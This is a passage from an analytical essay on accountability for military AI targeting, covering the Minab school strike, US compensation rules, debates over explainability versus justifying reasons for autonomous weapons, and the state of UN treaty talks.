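China's government did not accept that the bombing was an accident. Pickering's visit was still worthwhile, because he gave Chinese officials an account of the specific maps, addresses and decisions involved. They could check it against what they knew and say which parts they did not believe. The Minab families have only anonymous and sometimes conflicting accounts in the press.

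China was also in a much stronger position than the families. It was a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and Washington wanted to repair the relationship. The United States is still fighting Iran, but it has compensated Iranian families before. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Eight years later, in a settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

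### What US rules provide and what the families have received

US rules largely let officials decide whether to make amends. A 2016 executive order told government agencies to acknowledge responsibility for civilian casualties and offer condolences, including payments, where appropriate. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to three million dollars a year on *ex gratia* payments. A 2023 Pentagon instruction added procedures for assessing and responding to civilian harm. None of these gives a bereaved family an enforceable right to money or an explanation.

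The Pentagon has sometimes acted quickly under this discretion. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls that the government called this strike a "tragic mistake" and the 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". The families of the dead could reasonably want more than these phrases, but they at least had an admission that American forces were responsible.

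The Pentagon could make *ex gratia* payments to the Minab families without waiting for its inquiry to assign blame, but it would have to get the money to them in Iran despite the war and American sanctions. An acknowledgement would not face these obstacles. It could state that American missiles hit the school, that the building was not a military target, and that an analyst had recorded the change in 2019.

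By June the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. Associated Press's reconstruction, published about four months after the strike, mentions no apology or payment to the families. It also reports that the families' own government required parents to attend a state funeral, and that families feared its retribution if they spoke publicly.

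On 20 October a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. Hegseth said that the investigation was still going on and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026).

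## Autonomous weapons: how a demand for explainability differs from a demand for reasons

The missiles that hit the school in Minab went where people had sent them, but most diplomacy about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which find their own targets after someone activates them. Governments, campaigners and the Red Cross often demand that such weapons be explainable, so that people can understand why a weapon produced a given output. This demand differs from the reasons requirement, though the two are easy to confuse. A fully explainable weapon can still kill someone for no good reason, and a commander can have an excellent reason for a strike even when the system that proposed it is opaque.

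### Why users might need to understand a weapon

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon picks an area, a period of time and a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, rather than the specific target they would pick with a rifle. The weapon then attacks whatever matches the profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that the officer therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Because the law leaves judgements about lawfulness to humans, the officer has to assess every possible strike before any happens.

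Nobody can do this without predicting the weapon's behaviour, and a machine that nobody understands is hard to predict. If a neural network recognises tanks by features that no one can identify, the officer can't rule out that it would also attack a combine harvester. The ICRC calls the use of a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain "tantamount to blind firing". It concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, which would make the weapon itself illegal, not just a particular attack with it. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that go on learning after launch, and about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander could only estimate as a set of probabilities.

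Explanations also help engineers repair a weapon. If it attacks an ambulance, an engineer who learns that it reacted to the roof rack knows what to correct. They also help establish responsibility, since a commander can fairly plead ignorance about a mistake that no one could have foreseen. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), calls users' "functional understanding" a key part of meaningful human control and thinks meaningful accountability is impossible without it.

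The ICRC wants a treaty to ban opaque autonomous weapons, but its wording leaves an important case unclear. The summary of its paper calls for a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. The recommendation in the main text covers only effects and uses "and" instead of "or". Suppose years of tests show that a neural network attacks only tanks, although no one knows how it recognises them. Users can predict its effects but can't explain its functioning. The summary would seem to ban this weapon, but the recommendation might not.

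*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood 2024) notes that the US Department of Defense also treats explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI. The department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and for controls that trained operators readily understand. But the directive doesn't ban a weapon merely because nobody can explain its outputs, so on this point it is less strict than the ICRC's position.

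### Wood's reply: soldiers need predictable weapons

Wood, a philosopher, argues that explainability matters much less to soldiers than these positions suggest. Many autonomous weapons use no AI. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the signals of an enemy radar. Some anti-tank munitions react to the sound or ground vibration of heavy vehicles, and a ship's close-in guns engage objects mainly by their speed and heading. Armed forces have used many such weapons for decades. Soldiers need to know when these weapons work and when they go wrong, which they can learn in training, but they don't need to know how to repair or redesign them.

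Other weapons contain AI simple enough for engineers to explain easily. Opacity can also be harmless in some tasks. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an American competition in simulated air combat, AI pilots outperformed humans in several respects. Wood thinks some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but a program in a close-range dogfight is unlikely to attack the wrong thing.

Critics say that weapons with an opaque way of choosing targets are unpredictable. Wood replies that nobody can predict exactly what any weapon will do, because nobody knows what it will meet. He discusses Arthur Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The people who launch it can't know what it will do inside, however reliable it is, because they have never seen the tunnels. The same would be true if they sent a soldier. Wood's test is whether users know how the weapon will respond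 to a tank, a bus or a crowd.

Explanations would add little to this knowledge during a mission. If no human supervises the weapon, no one is there to read them, and an explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the weapon might encounter a target. If a human can intervene, the explanation may mislead them. In an example Wood borrows from Rudin, a program highlights the parts of a photograph that count as evidence of a Siberian husky, and highlights almost the same parts as evidence of a flute. Soldiers in combat also have little time to read, and a short explanation may leave out whatever caused the mistake. Wood fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality, then let people with only general training operate systems they barely know.

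According to Wood, soldiers instead need long practice with a particular system. He compares the system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its handler usually knows what it will do and when it may misbehave. An animal psychologist could explain dogs in general and still predict this one less well than its handler. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six ways of sniffing, and Wood can distinguish the sniff that means food is nearby from the one that means Buddy is only hoping for some. A stranger with a written description of all six would not be able to tell them apart.

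Wood's military example is the *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down. The ship's combat system was not opaque in principle. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between the crew and the system, including overconfidence in the system and a poor interface. The US Navy's investigation supports this, because it found that the ship's own data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Anyone who had compared the crew's reports with the data could have refuted them without knowing how the software worked.

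The argument is persuasive about soldiers in combat, but Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and that systems do not learn during a mission, so he leaves out some of the weapons that most worry the ICRC. He also accepts that explanations help the engineers who design and repair systems. Engineers need this help most when conditions change. Suppose a network trained to find tanks in winter photographs actually responds to their tracks in the snow. It could pass every winter test and fail once the snow melted. An engineer who knew about the tracks could predict this failure, but a handler who had worked with the system only in winter would have no warning.

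The comparison with dogs also depends on feedback. Wood could learn what each sniff meant by seeing whether there was food. An analyst who works with a system like Lavender may rarely find out whether a man who died was a militant. After 500 strikes, the analyst may know which sort of person the system tends to mark, but not which people it marked by mistake. The comparison works much better for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because its crew soon sees whether it hit one.

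### Judgement as a limited supply

Wood has since become more cautious about using opaque systems. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a commander should by default avoid them. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and stress run down and rest restores, so "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". They think a commander should use an opaque system only when she would otherwise run out of judgement and neither her colleagues nor more predictable software could relieve her.

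In one example, an enemy is massing forces but has not yet attacked. The commander can handle the present threats but not a second front or sabotage behind her lines. If either happened, she could let an opaque system analyse some of the surveillance data, or let it launch interceptors when certain triggers occur. She might hand over the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. The right choice depends on how well she knows her own limits. Superiors should take the decision away from officers who lack the honesty or experience to make it.

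This is sensible advice about interceptors. It is riskier for decisions about people, because the commander would start to rely on the system just when she had little capacity for judgement left to check its recommendations. Wood and Rebera, who want to stop officers from losing their skills, suggest that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no such capacity left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But a commander in that state would read target folders poorly and have nothing in reserve for an emergency.

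They also describe a case in which security services use an opaque program to spot threats, and it flags someone. A human reviewer watches the video, sees that the person is unarmed and prevents any harm. If the same program had controlled an autonomous weapon, the person might have died before anyone looked. The reviewer could catch this mistake because video can show whether someone is armed. The van driver's score is harder to review because video of a man driving a van neither confirms nor refutes that he is a militia courier.

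### Four systems compared

A system can be autonomous without being opaque, and opaque without being autonomous. Four examples cover the combinations:

- An anti-radiation missile homes on radar signals by a method that engineers can fully explain.
- A loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, recognises tanks with a neural network.
- A rule-based target list names everyone who visited a listed militia site at least ten times in a month, and an officer decides whom to attack.
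- An opaque model gives the van driver's phone a score of 0.91, and an officer decides whether to attack him.

| System | When someone could have a justifying reason | What explaining the system would add |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | The officer who launches it has one if the radars in the area belong to the enemy's air defences | Nothing that the officer doesn't already know |
| Loitering munition | The officer who launches it has one if the vehicles it will attack are enemy tanks | A better idea of what it might hit by mistake |
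| Rule-based target list | The officer who approves the strike has one only with other evidence about the person | The rule, which is no reason to kill anyone |
| Opaque score | The officer who approves the strike has one only with other evidence about the person | Something to check |

A radar-homing missile shows why people confuse explainability with reasons. The missile strikes a place because a radar was transmitting there, and this is also most of the justification for the strike, because an enemy air-defence radar helps to shoot down aircraft. If the radar turns out to belong to a civilian airport, the same explanation still holds but no longer justifies the strike.

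An officer who launches an autonomous weapon needs a general reason that will be true of whatever it hits, and whether there is one depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Suppose tests show that a type of loitering munition attacks 95 per cent of the tanks it sees and 2 per cent of the tractors. In a desert valley with 40 enemy tanks and no other vehicles, these munitions will attack about 38 tanks and nothing else. In farmland with 4 tanks and 200 tractors, they will attack about 4 tanks and 4 tractors.

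The munitions are equally predictable in both places. In the valley, the officer could truthfully say to everyone they attacked, "You were in one of the tanks advancing on us." In the farmland this would be false about half the time, so the officer could reliably predict before launch that they would lack a reason for many of the attacks. An explanation might help engineers reduce the 2 per cent, but until they did, the officer would do best to use the munitions somewhere else.

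When a system only recommends a target, the officer is considering a particular person and needs a reason for killing that person. The rule-based list would name the van driver because he visited the warehouse eleven times, but those visits justify killing him no better than the opaque score does. Footage of him unloading rockets would give the officer a reason, whichever system had flagged him.

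A distinction in Wood's 2026 paper on trust helps to explain why predictability isn't enough. Drawing on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into the words people use about trust, Wood separates words about performance, such as "reliable" and "capable", from moral words, such as "sincere" and "ethical". A targeting system can improve in one respect and get worse in the other. If engineers program it to hold fire whenever civilians may be nearby, it will be less reliable at hitting targets, but the army will have better reasons for the remaining strikes. Predictability is a matter of performance, so an officer who can predict perfectly which men a system will mark still has to ask whether those men are liable to be attacked.

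### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to opacity. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that even a machine that always attacked the right people would not do so for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and can't treat anything as a reason. They compare it to a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he longs to kill members of the enemy's main ethnic group. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy soldiers, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine has no hatred, so they also consider a sociopath who follows the rules but feels nothing about the people he kills.

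This objection is hard to apply to the anti-radiation missile. The missile has no reasons, but nobody expects it to have any, because the officer who launched it had reasons. Purves and colleagues are concerned with weapons that take over a moral judgement a soldier would otherwise make, and how much of it a weapon takes over depends on the task. In the valley full of tanks, the officer has made nearly the whole judgement before launch, whereas an officer who sends a weapon to search a town for "militants" has made very little of it. Explainability does not answer the objection, because a machine would still have no reasons of its own for killing someone even if engineers could read its every step.

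The objection doesn't apply directly to targeting recommendations, because a human can act for the right reasons on a machine's advice. But the human has to have those reasons. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male may be as unable as the machine to explain why this man should die. The reasons requirement is also less demanding than the objection in one respect, because it requires only that someone could give a good reason for the killing. The racist soldier's commander could do that, whatever the soldier's motives were.

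Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins raised a different objection in 2020, on behalf of enemy soldiers. They think soldiers on opposing sides are bound by a kind of contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other humans, who can understand the value of a human life. An officer can't transfer this permission to attack to a machine. Using an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract and disrespects the soldiers it attacks, even if it never hits a civilian.

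This might explain why some people find death by robot more disturbing than death by artillery. But soldiers have probably never agreed to anything so specific, and conscripts may have agreed to nothing. The contract would also seem to forbid sea mines and anti-radiation missiles, which select particular ships and radar crews without a human's decision, although few people think using these weapons betrays the enemy. And the contract doesn't cover the van driver, a civilian who has given up no rights. He could complain that the army had no good grounds for treating him as a fighter, and his complaint would be the same whether a person or a machine chose him.

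Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They ask whether using the weapons would distribute risk fairly, and don't argue that it would save the most lives overall. Engineers build bridges to a certain tolerance, and if a bridge that meets a proper standard collapses, it may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think governments should regulate autonomous weapons in a similar way, and that some will distribute risk fairly enough for armies to use them, even though they will sometimes kill the wrong people.

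Their argument suggests that an army could tell each civilian near the fighting, "We used the weapon that was least likely to harm you." This might be an acceptable answer to a farmer whose tractor a munition mistook for a tank, if such mistakes were very rare in that area. The officer who launched the munition was attacking tanks and had not singled out the farmer. It is a much worse answer to the van driver's family, because an officer had the driver's name and score and could have found out more about him. Human approval can therefore raise the standard a killing has to meet, because it gives someone the chance to investigate the particular person.

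### Rules for weapons and rules for targets

The main international talks deal with autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Countries decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of the convention's group of governmental experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon can fit this description even if a human set the target's parameters. Lavender and Skynet do not fit it, and the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons also excludes decision-support systems like these.

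Explainability seems to have dropped out of the group's draft for a time. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. By July, a draft report included all four, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC called the draft a strong basis for a treaty but criticised it for not banning autonomous weapons that target people, and for no longer limiting autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

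The limit that the group removed would do more than an explainability clause to ensure that officers have reasons. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while. The bus is a military objective only while they use it, so an officer's reason for attacking it may be true at launch but false when the weapon strikes. A tank's function is far less likely to change. An explainable weapon could attack the bus after the soldiers had left, and its records could accurately show that it had recognised the right bus.

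A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a similar rationale. Even if a weapon correctly recognises a soldier from a distance, the soldier may be wounded or try to surrender before it strikes, and the officer's reason for the attack would no longer hold. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

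The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN preparatory committee. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to start negotiating an agreement that year, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to do so. But the conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. So for at least two more years, any international duty to make autonomous weapons explainable will probably have to come from existing law, as the ICRC interprets it.

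The work of Article 36, a British organisation that helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", also contains ideas for rules on targeting recommendations. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers could argue that software that only recommends targets is also a means or method of warfare, and so must be reviewed.

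In a 2016 paper, Article 36 listed what meaningful human control requires. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users should have accurate information about how it works and where they are using it. Humans should be able to judge and act in time, and someone should be accountable. The organisation wrote this list for autonomous weapons, but most of it also makes sense for AI-based targeting. In the van driver's case, users would need to know that the warehouse is now a furniture store, and timely judgement would require more than a glance at his name. In a 2019 paper, Article 36 objected to weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets, partly because they reduce people to data. The same objection could apply to a system that scores people by their phone records, even though a human approves each strike.

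A demand for explainability supports rules on how engineers design, test and document a system. Such rules are useful even for a gun that shoots down missiles, where no one is owed a reason. Rules about the target folder follow instead from a demand for reasons. For example, an army could require the folder to contain evidence about the person or place that someone has checked without relying on the model, and to name whoever checked it. It could also forbid approval until an officer has had time to read this evidence. These rules would apply whether the target came from a neural network, a readable checklist or an informant, so governments could adopt them without first agreeing on what counts as AI or as an autonomous weapon. Governments also wouldn't need to wait for the talks in Geneva, because armed forces already write their own instructions on how to prepare targets.
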